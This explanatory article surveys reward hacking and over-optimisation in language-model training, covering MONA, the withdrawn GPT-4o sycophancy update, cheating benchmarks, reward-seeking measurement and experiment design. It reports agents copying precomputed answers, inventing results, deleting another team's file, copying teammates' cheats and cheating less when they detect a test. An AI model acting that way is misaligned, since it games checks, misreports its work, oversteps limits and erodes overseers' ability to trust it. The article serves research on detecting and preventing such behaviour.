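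The third task is a small grid world in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera and push in a second box for another point. Because the task is simple, the researchers could vary how many future steps training takes into account. With accurate approval from the overseer, looking one step ahead was enough to learn the intended behaviour, while looking much further ahead led the agent to block the camera. Less accurate approval required a longer horizon for good performance, but even with a lot of noise some horizons worked without any hacking. Lengthening the planning horizon is thus another way to increase optimisation pressure, and the best length depends on how accurate the approval is.

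MONA loses its protection if approval depends on outcomes. When Farquhar and colleagues calculated approval in the loan task by passing each summary to a fixed copy of the model and scoring the copy's decision, the dependence on nationality returned.

MONA also does not prevent hacks that take a single step, such as replacing the tests in Wong and colleagues' benchmark, where the whole exploit fits in one answer. An agent trained with MONA could still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action.

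Agents trained with MONA won't learn good strategies that the overseer can't recognise in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought the move was a blunder, so training on their approval would have discouraged it. Giving up such moves brings no benefit in Go, because winning is exactly defined. MONA makes more sense when the final reward is unreliable and people can't tell a brilliant plan from a harmful one. The researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 and advised better monitoring first.

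## What observations of released models show and cannot show

Experiments such as those on MONA and on planted loopholes change one safeguard and hold the rest of the training fixed. Developers seldom do this between releases. They may change the training data, the rewards, the amount of reinforcement learning and several safeguards, so if a new model cheats less, any of these changes could be the reason. They also seldom publish matching versions trained with and without one safeguard.

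Outsiders also seldom know how hard the developer optimised. In the invented example from the start, suppose one company uses method A and stops at a distance of 5, while another uses method B and stops at 1. Their models would get true rewards of 2.50 and 0.85. Anyone comparing the two models would conclude that A was nearly three times as good, even though B gives more true reward at every distance beyond 2.

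### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Even the developer may not know which change to a model caused a problem. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) describes the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback and memory, and fresher data. One change was an extra reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that ChatGPT users give to answers.

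Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. OpenAI added that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

A small change in weighting can have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 1 point higher than a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering answer 2 points higher. The candid answer wins by 0.4 points if ratings count for 20% of the total, but the flattering answer wins by 0.2 points if they count for 40%.

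OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but internal testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and no evaluation used for the launch decision tracked it. OpenAI launched the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

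The trial was a weak check because it measured much the same thing as the new reward signal, namely whether users liked the answers. Eisenstein and colleagues found a similar problem with a judge that shared training data with the proxies. The case shows how a proxy failure can pass a company's checks, but not which safeguards work better than others. OpenAI did not publish a version of the update without the ratings signal, so its explanation is still a judgement.

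### Thirteen models on the same tasks

Independent evaluators can at least give every model the same tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek as agents that could run commands and edit files. The tasks included cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. All of them could be solved honestly, but the working folders also made shortcuts possible.

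The benchmark scores correctness and cheating separately. A hidden program recomputes the right answer, and fixed rules search the agent's log for exploits. In one run, OpenAI's o3 had to extract certain identifiers from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps if done honestly. The model found a file containing the precomputed answer and copied it in two steps, so the benchmark counted the run as both correct and an exploit. In another run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero invented plausible accuracy figures for a machine learning model and submitted an empty file as the model.

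The exploit rate depends partly on what counts as an exploit. The task description did not mention the file that o3 found, and some people would consider using it resourceful, though few would say the same of the invented figures.

Each task also had a harder variant, which had the same shortcuts but required more work to solve honestly. Successful honest solutions took a median of 12 tool calls on the standard tasks and 23 on the harder ones. The table shows exploit rates for seven of the models.

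| Model | Standard tasks | Harder variants |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

All 13 rates rose on the harder variants, though the order of the models barely changed. The increases for the two Claude 4.5 models are not individually statistically significant. Their observed rates of zero on the standard tasks are compatible with true rates of up to 1.3%.

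### What the DeepSeek pair isolates

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and pretraining, and Thaman tested them in the same environment. The gap between 0.6% (95% interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%) is too large to be chance. The difference must therefore come from what DeepSeek did after pretraining.

V3 and R1-Zero differ in more than their reinforcement learning. DeepSeek developed V3 mainly through supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, but applied reinforcement learning to R1-Zero directly after pretraining. R1-Zero might cheat more because reinforcement learning taught it to, or because it never had the fine-tuning that might have discouraged cheating. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 says that V3 had some reinforcement learning too, so this is not a comparison of models with and without it. Separating the two explanations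 would require at least one more model, trained with V3's fine-tuning and then R1-Zero's reinforcement learning.

Thaman calls the comparison observational and supports it with the same pattern at other companies. For example, OpenAI's reasoning models cheated more than GPT-4o. The Anthropic pair is less convincing. Thaman counts Claude 3.7 Sonnet as leaning more towards reinforcement learning than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the newer model may have received more of it. If so, Anthropic reduced cheating while using more reinforcement learning, and the benchmark cannot show how.

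The separate results for each task family add little. Thaman's sample sizes imply about 275 scored runs per model, so V3's overall rate corresponds to roughly two exploits, which is too few to produce the non-zero rates that the paper reports for V3 in all four families.

The benchmark's strongest causal evidence comes from changing the test environment. Thaman hardened it by restricting file access, protecting the scoring files and checking each step more strictly. Exploit rates fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success barely changed (83.2% before, 82.8% after). Because the models stayed the same, the hardening caused the fall. But this shows how to make cheating harder for a model that has already been trained, and a policy trained in the hardened environment might have found other exploits.

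### The newest models cheat less

Models released in late 2026 seem to have improved. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026, and it includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, the tracker gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data.

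OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places.

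These differences are large enough to matter to anyone choosing a model, but they do not show which training methods caused them. Rates for Google's three models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a model's developer is a poor predictor of its rate.

Gray Swan also uses a broader definition of cheating than Thaman, so the two sets of rates are not comparable. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the definition as covering tampering with the scorer, undermining a task's purpose and crossing a boundary. One agent, asked to free space in a shared storage area, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using.

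### How the setting changes the rate

Models that tie on one benchmark can differ on another. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports early results from a benchmark still in development, on which Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. Gray Swan gives the two models the same score.

Fable 5.2 also cheated less when told it was being tested. In one environment built to tempt agents into cheating, its cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% when peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered the rate of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. If a model can recognise a test without being told, its score may understate how often it cheats in ordinary use. This was a few days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

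Some of the cheating was also hard to spot. At first, peralice thought several flagged runs were grading errors because Fable 5.2 had described an honest solution, but the code used materially different numbers from those in the description.

Asking a model not to cheat has had less consistent effects. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) gives reward hacking rates for several versions of a prompt. The rate was 80% of runs with the original, 80% with "Please do not cheat" added, and 95% with a request to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended.

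Other agents can influence whether an agent cheats more than instructions do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% cheated if the teammate's work had been accepted. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". Cheating also carried over to new problems, where the rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had seen an empty record.

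Vaid used the same models while varying what the agents saw, so these experiments support a causal conclusion, which a comparison of released models does not. They also show that a low rate for a single agent may not hold for a team.

### Fewer exploits and reward-seeking

Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from *reward-seeking*, which means acting on beliefs about what the grader will reward. A model that considers faking a test result but does the work properly because it expects the grader to notice is seeking reward without hacking. Its developers would not like that reason for avoiding cheating. A simple game-playing program that circles endlessly to collect points is hacking without seeking reward, because it has no concept of a grader.

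Ordinary tests cannot separate a reward-seeking model from one that wants to do what its developers intend, so long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate them by changing what a model believes about its grader:

1. They write thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and company memos, describing a world in which the grader wants one behaviour and the developer wants the opposite.
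2. They fine-tune a copy of the model on these documents.
3. They fine-tune another copy on documents in which the grader and the developer have swapped preferences.
4. They give both copies the same tasks and compare their behaviour.

If the grader's preference matters more to the model, each copy will lean towards whatever it believes the grader wants. Let $p_1$ be the rate of a behaviour in the copy that believes the grader wants it and the developer does not, and $p_2$ its rate in the copy that believes the reverse. The measure is the difference between the two log-odds, or *logits*:

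$$\log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}-\log\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}.$$

A positive value means the model's behaviour agrees with the grader. The logit keeps the measure sensitive when a behaviour is already very common or very rare.

The two preferences must conflict. In preliminary experiments, the documents described only one party's wishes, and models inferred that other parties wanted the same thing, so a model that adopted the grader's preferred style might have been trying to please its users. The researchers use documents instead of stating the preferences in the prompt because a capable model may recognise such a prompt as a test.

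The researchers validated the method on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, which they had each trained to please a different party: the grader, the user or the developer. The method identified the right party in most cases. The main exception was the version trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader on three of four evaluations. The researchers think this version had not thoroughly learned to favour users.

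### One training run at several strengths

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from one reinforcement learning run in the development of o3. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training, so these checkpoints are not the o3 that OpenAI released. Because they come from one run, the checkpoints differ mainly in how much training they had, which avoids many of the other differences that confuse comparisons between released models.

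In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but needs that tool to finish the job. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

On the logit scale, the difference grows from about 0.7 to 4.2, which means the model became far more sensitive to what it believed the grader wanted. A test given only to the copies in the honesty column would not detect this change. It would show only that promise-breaking fell from 24% to 9% over the same period. Visible exploits can therefore decrease while reward-seeking increases, if the model expects the grader to punish exploits.

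The researchers also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 evaluations, the later checkpoints followed the grader more often when it conflicted with users, the developer or a fictional European law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so the later models had not simply become more responsive to the documents in general. The trend was strong on two of the four main coding evaluations and mixed on the other two.

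Training a model to hack can strengthen its tendency to shift towards the grader's preference. In gpt-oss-120b, the average shift was 33 percentage points before such training and 86 afterwards.

The o3 result comes from a single run, and reinforcement learning may not always have this effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The models and their training differ in many ways, so the failed replication limits how far the o3 result generalises but does not show that it was wrong.

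Developers may have taught the models with low cheating rates on Gray Swan's test to value honest work, or to expect graders to catch cheating. The cheating rate alone cannot distinguish the two, so none of this means that these models are reward-seekers.

### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Varied training should make it harder for a model to rely on tricks that work in only one environment. But it may favour working out what the grader rewards, a strategy that works in every environment. *Physics of RL* proposes this hypothesis based on a mathematical toy model. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to test such arguments, with a framework that quantifies the training pressures that make some traits more common during reinforcement learning.

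A simplified example shows how variety in training environments could favour reward-seeking. Suppose a model gets 600 training updates, and every 100 updates multiply by 10 the odds of a successful strategy relative to an unsuccessful default. In each environment, a habit specific to that environment starts with odds of 1 to 100. Reward-seeking starts with odds of 1 to 100,000, but what the model learns about it in one environment carries over to the others.

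| Result after 600 updates | One environment | Six environments, 100 updates each |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of the local habit | 10,000 to 1 | 1 to 10 |
| Odds of reward-seeking | 10 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| Share of behaviour that is reward-seeking | 0.1% | 90% |

When the 600 updates are split evenly across six environments, only 100 reinforce each habit specific to one environment, while all 600 reinforce reward-seeking. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, enough variety likewise lets reward-seeking dominate even when it starts out very rare.

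The effect depends on how well reward-seeking transfers. If it transferred only half as well, so that 600 updates multiplied its odds by 1,000 instead of a million, it would make up about 1% of behaviour in the six-environment case. An honest approach that works in every environment would gain from variety in the same way, and it would stay ahead of reward-seeking if it started out more common and earned as much reward.

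## How to design a fair comparison

*EnGRICH* (2026) compares four training conditions that differ only in the reward model. They share the same prompts, starting policy, settings and generation budget, and the evaluators are independent of the rewards. Even a design this closely matched can favour one method, because the measure of optimisation pressure, the range tested, the tuning, the judge and the number of runs can each change which method seems better. For example, the *EnGRICH* runs lasted 100 steps, but in the coding benchmark of Wong and colleagues, untreated models learned to hack only after about 80 to 100 steps.

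### Choosing a measure of strength

The ranking of two methods can change with the unit used to measure optimisation strength. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) compares best-of-n sampling with *rewind-and-repeat*, which keeps drawing outputs until one scores above a threshold. If a share $w$ of the reference policy's outputs pass the threshold, rewind-and-repeat needs $1/w$ draws on average and drifts $\log(1/w)$ nats from the reference policy. Judged by the score used for selection, its output beats a random reference output with probability $1-w/2$, while the output of best-of-n sampling does so with probability $n/(n+1)$ if ties are rare.

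| Basis of comparison | Best-of-n win rate | Rewind-and-repeat win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Equal cost: 10 draws on average | 90.9% | 95.0% |
| Equal drift: 2.3 nats | 96.3% | 95.0% |

Best-of-n sampling overtakes rewind-and-repeat at equal drift from the starting model because it can use 26 draws. Rewind-and-repeat is the better choice when the number of draws must be limited, and best-of-n is better when the priority is staying close to the starting model.

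KL divergence is the usual scale for optimisation pressure, although Gao and colleagues advise against using it to compare different algorithms. One difficulty is that best-of-n sampling reaches only low KL values. Drawing 60,000 samples amounts to about 10 nats, whereas the PPO plots of Coste and colleagues extend to a KL of 150. If that figure is in nats, matching the methods on KL compares the paper's whole best-of-n curve, which ends at 12,500 draws (8.4 nats), with the first 6% of the PPO range, and best-of-n sampling would need more than $10^{65}$ draws to cover the rest.

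The two readings also come from different formulas. The PPO formula takes half the average squared log-ratio, whereas the true KL divergence is the average log-ratio. The average of a square is never less than the square of the average, so if Coste and colleagues applied the formula to whole answers, a reading of 150 means a true KL divergence of at most $\sqrt{300}$, or about 17 nats. If they applied it to each token and added the results, the true figure could be much higher. A comparison based on KL should therefore use the same estimator for both methods, or at least check that the two estimators agree on a policy whose KL divergence is known.

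### Errors in measuring drift

Many papers treat the best-of-n formula, $\log n-(n-1)/n$, as exact, but Beirami and colleagues prove that it is only an upper bound. The reason is easiest to see from the percentile of the chosen output, which has the density $nu^{n-1}$. The KL divergence of that density from a uniform one is

$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log(nu^{n-1})\,du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

This would be the exact KL divergence if every percentile were a different output. But a model can write the same output more than once, so one output can occupy a range of percentiles. Merging those percentiles can lower the KL divergence but never raise it.

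The table compares the formula with the actual drift, in nats, for two simple reference policies.

| Draws | Formula | Actual drift, 10,000 equally likely outputs | Actual drift, two equally likely outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 0.69 |
| 12,500 | 8.4 | 8.4 | 0.69 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 9.2 | 0.69 |

With two outputs of different quality, selection can at most return the better one every time. This doubles that output's probability, so the drift never exceeds $\log 2$.

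The formula is accurate when the model is unlikely to repeat an answer within $n$ draws, which is usually the case for long answers. It can overestimate drift for short factual answers, as it did at only about 20 draws in tests of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on prompts such as "What is the capital of France?" Published curves that rely on the formula may therefore understate how well best-of-n sampling does for a given amount of drift. Beirami and colleagues offer a better estimate, which uses the reference policy's probability of the returned output.

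Reinforcement learning has no such formula for KL divergence, and summing over every possible text is infeasible. Researchers usually sample answers from the trained policy and average the log-ratio of their probabilities under the trained and reference policies. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) explain in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that this estimate is correct on average but noisy, and that it can be negative even though KL divergence cannot. In the earlier example of a 90–10 policy and a 50–50 reference, the true divergence is 0.37 nats, but a single sample gives either 0.59 or −1.61.

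A popular alternative is never negative, but its variance can be unbounded. Amini and colleagues instead calculate the exact divergence between the two policies' next-token probabilities at each position in the sampled answers, then add up the results. Their estimate is also correct on average, and its variance is never higher than the plain estimate's. If each answer in the example were a single token, their estimate would be 0.37 every time.

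### Proxy reward, training steps and compute

Proxy reward is the quantity that developers optimise, and Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n sampling and PPO behave more alike on this scale. Comparing methods by proxy reward requires a common proxy, though. The lowest score from an ensemble and the score from a single reward model are different quantities, so researchers should also score every policy's outputs with one fixed proxy. Equal proxy rewards can still hide different errors. Dai and colleagues found that gold reward kept changing in runs that held proxy reward steady.

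Comparing methods at the same number of training steps can be misleading, because the distance a policy moves in one step depends on the learning rate, the batch size, the penalty and the spread of the rewards. A method that slows learning can look safe at step 500 because its policy has not yet reached the outputs on which the proxy fails.

Compute costs money, but a single total doesn't show when that money is spent. Coste and colleagues needed about 700 GPU-hours to generate and score 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. With best-of-n sampling, a developer pays again for every new prompt, while the main cost of reinforcement learning comes once, during training. Which method is cheaper therefore depends on how many prompts the system will answer.

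No scale is right for every purpose, so researchers should choose the main scale before they see the results, based on what a developer would hold fixed in practice. They should also plot the same runs on the other scales as a check.

### Sweeping past every peak

Each method should run until its true reward has clearly fallen, or to a preset limit if it does not fall. Stopping every method where the first one peaks favours that method. In the invented example from the start, a comparison that ended at method A's peak would show method B at 3.25 and miss its peak of 4.05.

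Three results are worth reporting for each method. The first is the peak, which is the best result a developer could get by knowing exactly when to stop. The second is the end point, which shows what happens when a developer optimises much too hard. The third is the loss from stopping at the wrong time, which matters because developers seldom know where the peak is. If a developer overshoots the peak by 3 units of distance, A loses 0.90 and B loses 0.45. In a real study, researchers should calculate this loss using a stopping rule that a developer could apply, such as a fixed KL budget, and set the rule before seeing the final results.

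For best-of-n sampling, one pool of outputs per prompt is enough to test every value of $n$. Coste and colleagues sort the pool by proxy score and calculate how often each output would score highest in a random subset of size $n$. In a pool of four with $n=2$, the top output scores highest in three of the six possible pairs, the second in two and the third in one. When $n$ equals the size of the pool, the result for each prompt depends on a single output, so the pool should be considerably larger than the largest $n$.

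### Equal tuning budgets

A method tested with more settings is more likely to score well by chance. Suppose all settings are equally good, and each measured win rate has a standard error of 3 percentage points, about the same as in the experiments of Rafailov and colleagues. On average, the highest-scoring of five settings will look 3.5 points better than it is, and the highest-scoring of 20 will look 5.6 points better. A method tested with 20 settings will therefore look about two points better than an equally good method tested with five.

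Trying the same number of settings for every method makes the bias from picking the best-scoring setting similar across methods. Testing the chosen settings on new prompts removes the part of the bias that comes from the prompts used to choose them. A setting may also have scored well because of a lucky training run, so researchers should repeat the training for each chosen setting with new random seeds.

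The budget should include everything a method uses. An ensemble of five reward models needs more training and scoring than a single model. HedgeTune and similar methods need true rewards for calibration, so a competing method should be able to use the same number for its own tuning.

Methods can have equal budgets but different settings. For each method, Coste and colleagues chose the KL penalty that gave the best final gold reward. With noisy labels, this was 0.1 for the ensemble that used the mean score and 0.01 for the other methods. Using one penalty for all of them would have put at least one at a disadvantage. But the choice relied on gold rewards, which a developer might not have.

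Researchers also need to check that methods with the same name do the same thing. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) analyses common ways of implementing a KL penalty. Subtracting the sampled log-ratio from the reward gives the correct gradient on average. Putting the same log-ratio in the loss only adds noise, because its gradient is the gradient of $\log\pi$, which averages to zero over the policy's own samples. The version usually used in GRPO relies on another estimator and gives a biased gradient. A report that "the KL penalty" failed is hard to interpret unless the researchers state which version they used.

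### An independent judge

A judge that shares a proxy's errors can reverse the ranking. Suppose the true reward has a variance of 1. Method A's proxy adds an error with a variance of 1, which the judge does not share. Method B's proxy adds an error with a variance of 1.5, and the judge makes exactly the same error. If all these quantities are independent and normally distributed, outputs that score three standard deviations above average on their own proxy get these results:

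| Method | Average true reward | Average score from the judge |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| B | 1.90 | 4.74 |

A is better, but the judge scores B more than twice as high.

Models that share training data or a pretrained model are likely to share some errors. Gao and colleagues list correlation between reward models as a reason results from gold-reward experiments might not carry over to real use. A gold scorer should therefore come from a different model family and be trained on different data, and a second judge should check the main results. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) repeats its main analysis with another gold reward model and with win rates from a GPT judge, and finds similar trends each time.

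Hidden tests are better where the task allows them, because they check the result directly. For open-ended answers, human ratings can check quality without relying on another model. Dai and colleagues explain that nearly all earlier studies of over-optimisation used synthetic judges because human evaluation is expensive and too slow to keep up with a training run.

LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* gives an idea of how many human votes a comparison needs. LMArena, which runs a public site for comparing chatbots, trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model with nine different reward models and collected 12,190 human votes on the results, or about 1,350 per model. At that rate, measuring three methods at ten optimisation strengths each would take about 40,000 votes, even with one run per method. Using human raters at a few points chosen in advance,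 such as the expected peak and the end of the run, is more practical. Human ratings are also a proxy, as the GPT-4o update showed when users in the trial liked a sycophantic model.

Detectors need independent checks too. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) had experts label 2,156 training episodes for reward hacking. They labelled another 13,091 by agreement among their own detectors, but measured detector accuracy only against the expert labels because using the others would have been circular. Likewise, if a control method penalises answers that a detector flags, researchers should not use that detector to count the remaining hacks.

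### Testing reward models under optimisation

Training a policy against every candidate reward model is the most direct test, but Frick, Li and colleagues (2025) call it prohibitively expensive in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. Researchers therefore often rank reward models by how accurately they identify the better of two answers. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) finds only a weak positive relationship between this accuracy and the quality of the policy trained against the reward model.

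In *R-Align*, for example, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same starting policy against two AI judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracy differed by at most 0.6 percentage points on each of three benchmarks. The training reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed while the one trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving.

Lai and colleagues then examined the reasons the judges gave for their correct verdicts. A judge might prefer the more sympathetic of two answers but cite its bullet points, in which case the policy could easily earn reward by adding bullet points. Depending on the benchmark, RRM-32B gave unsound reasons for 37–62% of its correct verdicts and Qwen3-14B for 20–40%. This difference could plausibly explain the collapse, though one pair of judges can't establish that it does. The test is less reliable for ranking judges, because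 Gemini 3 Pro prepared the reference reasons, decided whether other models' reasons matched them, and had the lowest rate of unsound reasons itself, at 2–6%. The researchers did check its decisions against human annotators.

Another approach is to measure over-optimisation directly. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) do this for 14 reward models on mathematics problems in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*. They draw up to 1,024 answers per problem and fit curves for the true reward, $f$, and the proxy reward, $g$, against $x$, the square root of the KL divergence. Their measure is the area between the curves divided by the area under the true curve:

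$$\gamma=\frac{\int_0^k |f(x)-g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}.$$

Lower $\gamma$ was associated with better policies under both best-of-64 sampling and PPO. However, $\gamma$ does not show whether the proxy steadily overestimates the true reward or the true reward will later fall. Suppose the proxy reward is $x$, the square root of the KL divergence in nats. A true reward of $0.68x$ would keep rising, while one of $x(1-0.2x)$ would peak at 6.25 nats and then fall. In both cases, $\gamma$ is about 0.47 over the range that 1,024 draws can reach, which ends at about 5.9 nats.

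Measuring $\gamma$ takes more than 500,000 answers per reward model, so Kim and colleagues looked for tests that predict it but need fewer answers. Comparing several right answers with several wrong ones from many different models predicted $\gamma$ well. Comparing one human-written solution with one from an untuned GPT-4 hardly predicted it, partly because the human solutions were much shorter. The tests that best predicted $\gamma$ were not the best at predicting PPO results, and the researchers warn against making $\gamma$ itself the goal.

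The choice of prompts also matters. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* reports that accuracy on prompts similar to those used in training was much better at identifying the best reward model for training than accuracy on a general benchmark. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) systematically transforms reward models' inputs to test whether high benchmark scores partly reflect overfitting.

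### Testing a reward on the policy's own failures

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *CriticHack* that a policy can improve at its task while learning to exploit its reward model. They trained a robot policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a reward model that judged camera images. Task success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate of wrong-drawer failures rose by 10.9 points. When they trained the same starting policy using the simulator's own record of success instead, task success rose by 13.9 points, and the 1.6-point change in wrong-drawer failures was within the margin of error.

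The reward model had looked accurate because most failures were easy to recognise. A successful attempt outscored a random failed one 85% of the time, but a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time. Wrong-drawer failures made up 17% of failures, so they had little effect on the average.

Luo and colleagues propose a test to run before training. They run the starting policy, label its failures and score every attempt with the reward model. Under a strong KL penalty, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is higher than the average across all the outcomes it can replace. Wrong-drawer failures averaged 0.61 and all attempts averaged 0.32, so the test predicted that training would make these failures more common. The test was right in all nine studies, and the researchers had recorded seven of the predictions before training. It uses 120 to 512 attempts, whereas a full training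 run uses 5,040. However, someone has to know which kind of failure to look for.

### How many training runs

If a method fails in one run in five, the chance that three runs all succeed is $0.8^3$, or 51%. An experiment with three seeds is therefore slightly more likely to miss the problem than to find it. The table gives the chance of seeing no failure.

| Runs | Method fails 1 time in 10 | Method fails 1 time in 5 | Method fails 2 times in 5 |
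|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 51% | 22% |
| 5 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| 10 | 35% | 11% | 0.6% |
| 14 | 23% | 4% | 0.1% |

Comparing two methods is harder still. Suppose one fails in a fifth of training runs and the other in a tenth. With three runs each, the riskier method will have more failures only 38% of the time. They will tie 47% of the time, and the riskier method will look safer 15% of the time. Testing each model on more prompts does not help, because the uncertainty comes from the training runs.

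Using few runs also limits how strong a statistical conclusion can be. Luo and colleagues used a permutation test, which checks how often randomly reassigning the runs to the two methods would produce a difference at least as large. They had five runs per method, and ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 252 ways, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/252, or 0.008, which is the value they report. With three runs per method, the smallest possible p-value is 2/20, or 0.10, even if every run of one method beats every run of the other.

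Three runs may be enough when quality declines gradually and differs little between runs. Coste and colleagues used a single PPO seed for many plots because they saw little variation. A single seed would be unsafe for a reward hack that the policy discovers by chance and then quickly adopts.

### A protocol for three methods

Here is one way researchers could compare a KL penalty, a chi-squared penalty and a worst-case ensemble of five reward models when training a small model to summarise text.

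1. Choose the main scale and range. Here this is KL divergence up to 64 nats, estimated in the same way for all three methods, because all three use the same reinforcement learning algorithm. Plan to plot the results against training steps, compute and the score from one fixed proxy as well.
2. Fix the starting policy, training prompts, human comparisons and algorithm. Add two controls, one trained without any protection and one trained directly on the gold reward.
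3. Choose a gold scorer from a different model family, trained on different data, and a second judge to check it. Test the reward models on the starting policy's own failures.
4. Set aside 500 prompts for tuning and another 1,000 for the final test.
5. Try eight settings per method in short runs of up to 4 nats, with the same total compute for each method. Choose the best setting using true rewards on the tuning prompts only.
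6. Fit a curve to each method's short runs and record predictions for the long runs, with a margin of error and the result that would count against each prediction.
7. Train each chosen setting with 14 new seeds until it reaches 64 nats. If a penalty holds the policy below that, record where it settles and add runs with a weaker penalty. Use at least five seeds for each control.
8. Score saved versions of every model on the final test prompts. Report the peak, the end point and the loss under a stopping rule fixed in step 6, and show every run separately as well as the average.
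9. Ask human raters to compare outputs from the predicted peaks and the end points, without telling them which method produced each one.

The predictions in step 6 might look like this. These invented numbers follow the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning, with $\alpha$ values of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.75 and $\beta$ values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3.

| Method | True reward at 4 nats | Predicted peak | Predicted true reward at 64 nats |
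|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | 1.31 | 1.36 at 7 nats | −0.32 |
| Chi-squared penalty | 1.25 | 1.40 at 12 nats | 0.55 |
| Worst-case ensemble | 1.08 | 1.34 at 20 nats | 1.01 |

The short runs favour the KL penalty, the peaks are nearly equal, and the predicted order at 64 nats is the reverse of the order at 4. But the predictions at 64 nats are sensitive to small changes in $\beta$. If $\beta$ for the KL penalty were 0.45 instead of 0.5, its true reward would rise by only 0.07 at 4 nats, which the short runs could easily miss, but by 0.83 at 64 nats, from −0.32 to 0.51, almost level with the chi-squared penalty. The researchers should therefore record a range for each prediction and, if the ranges overlap, state that the short runs do not predict which method will win.
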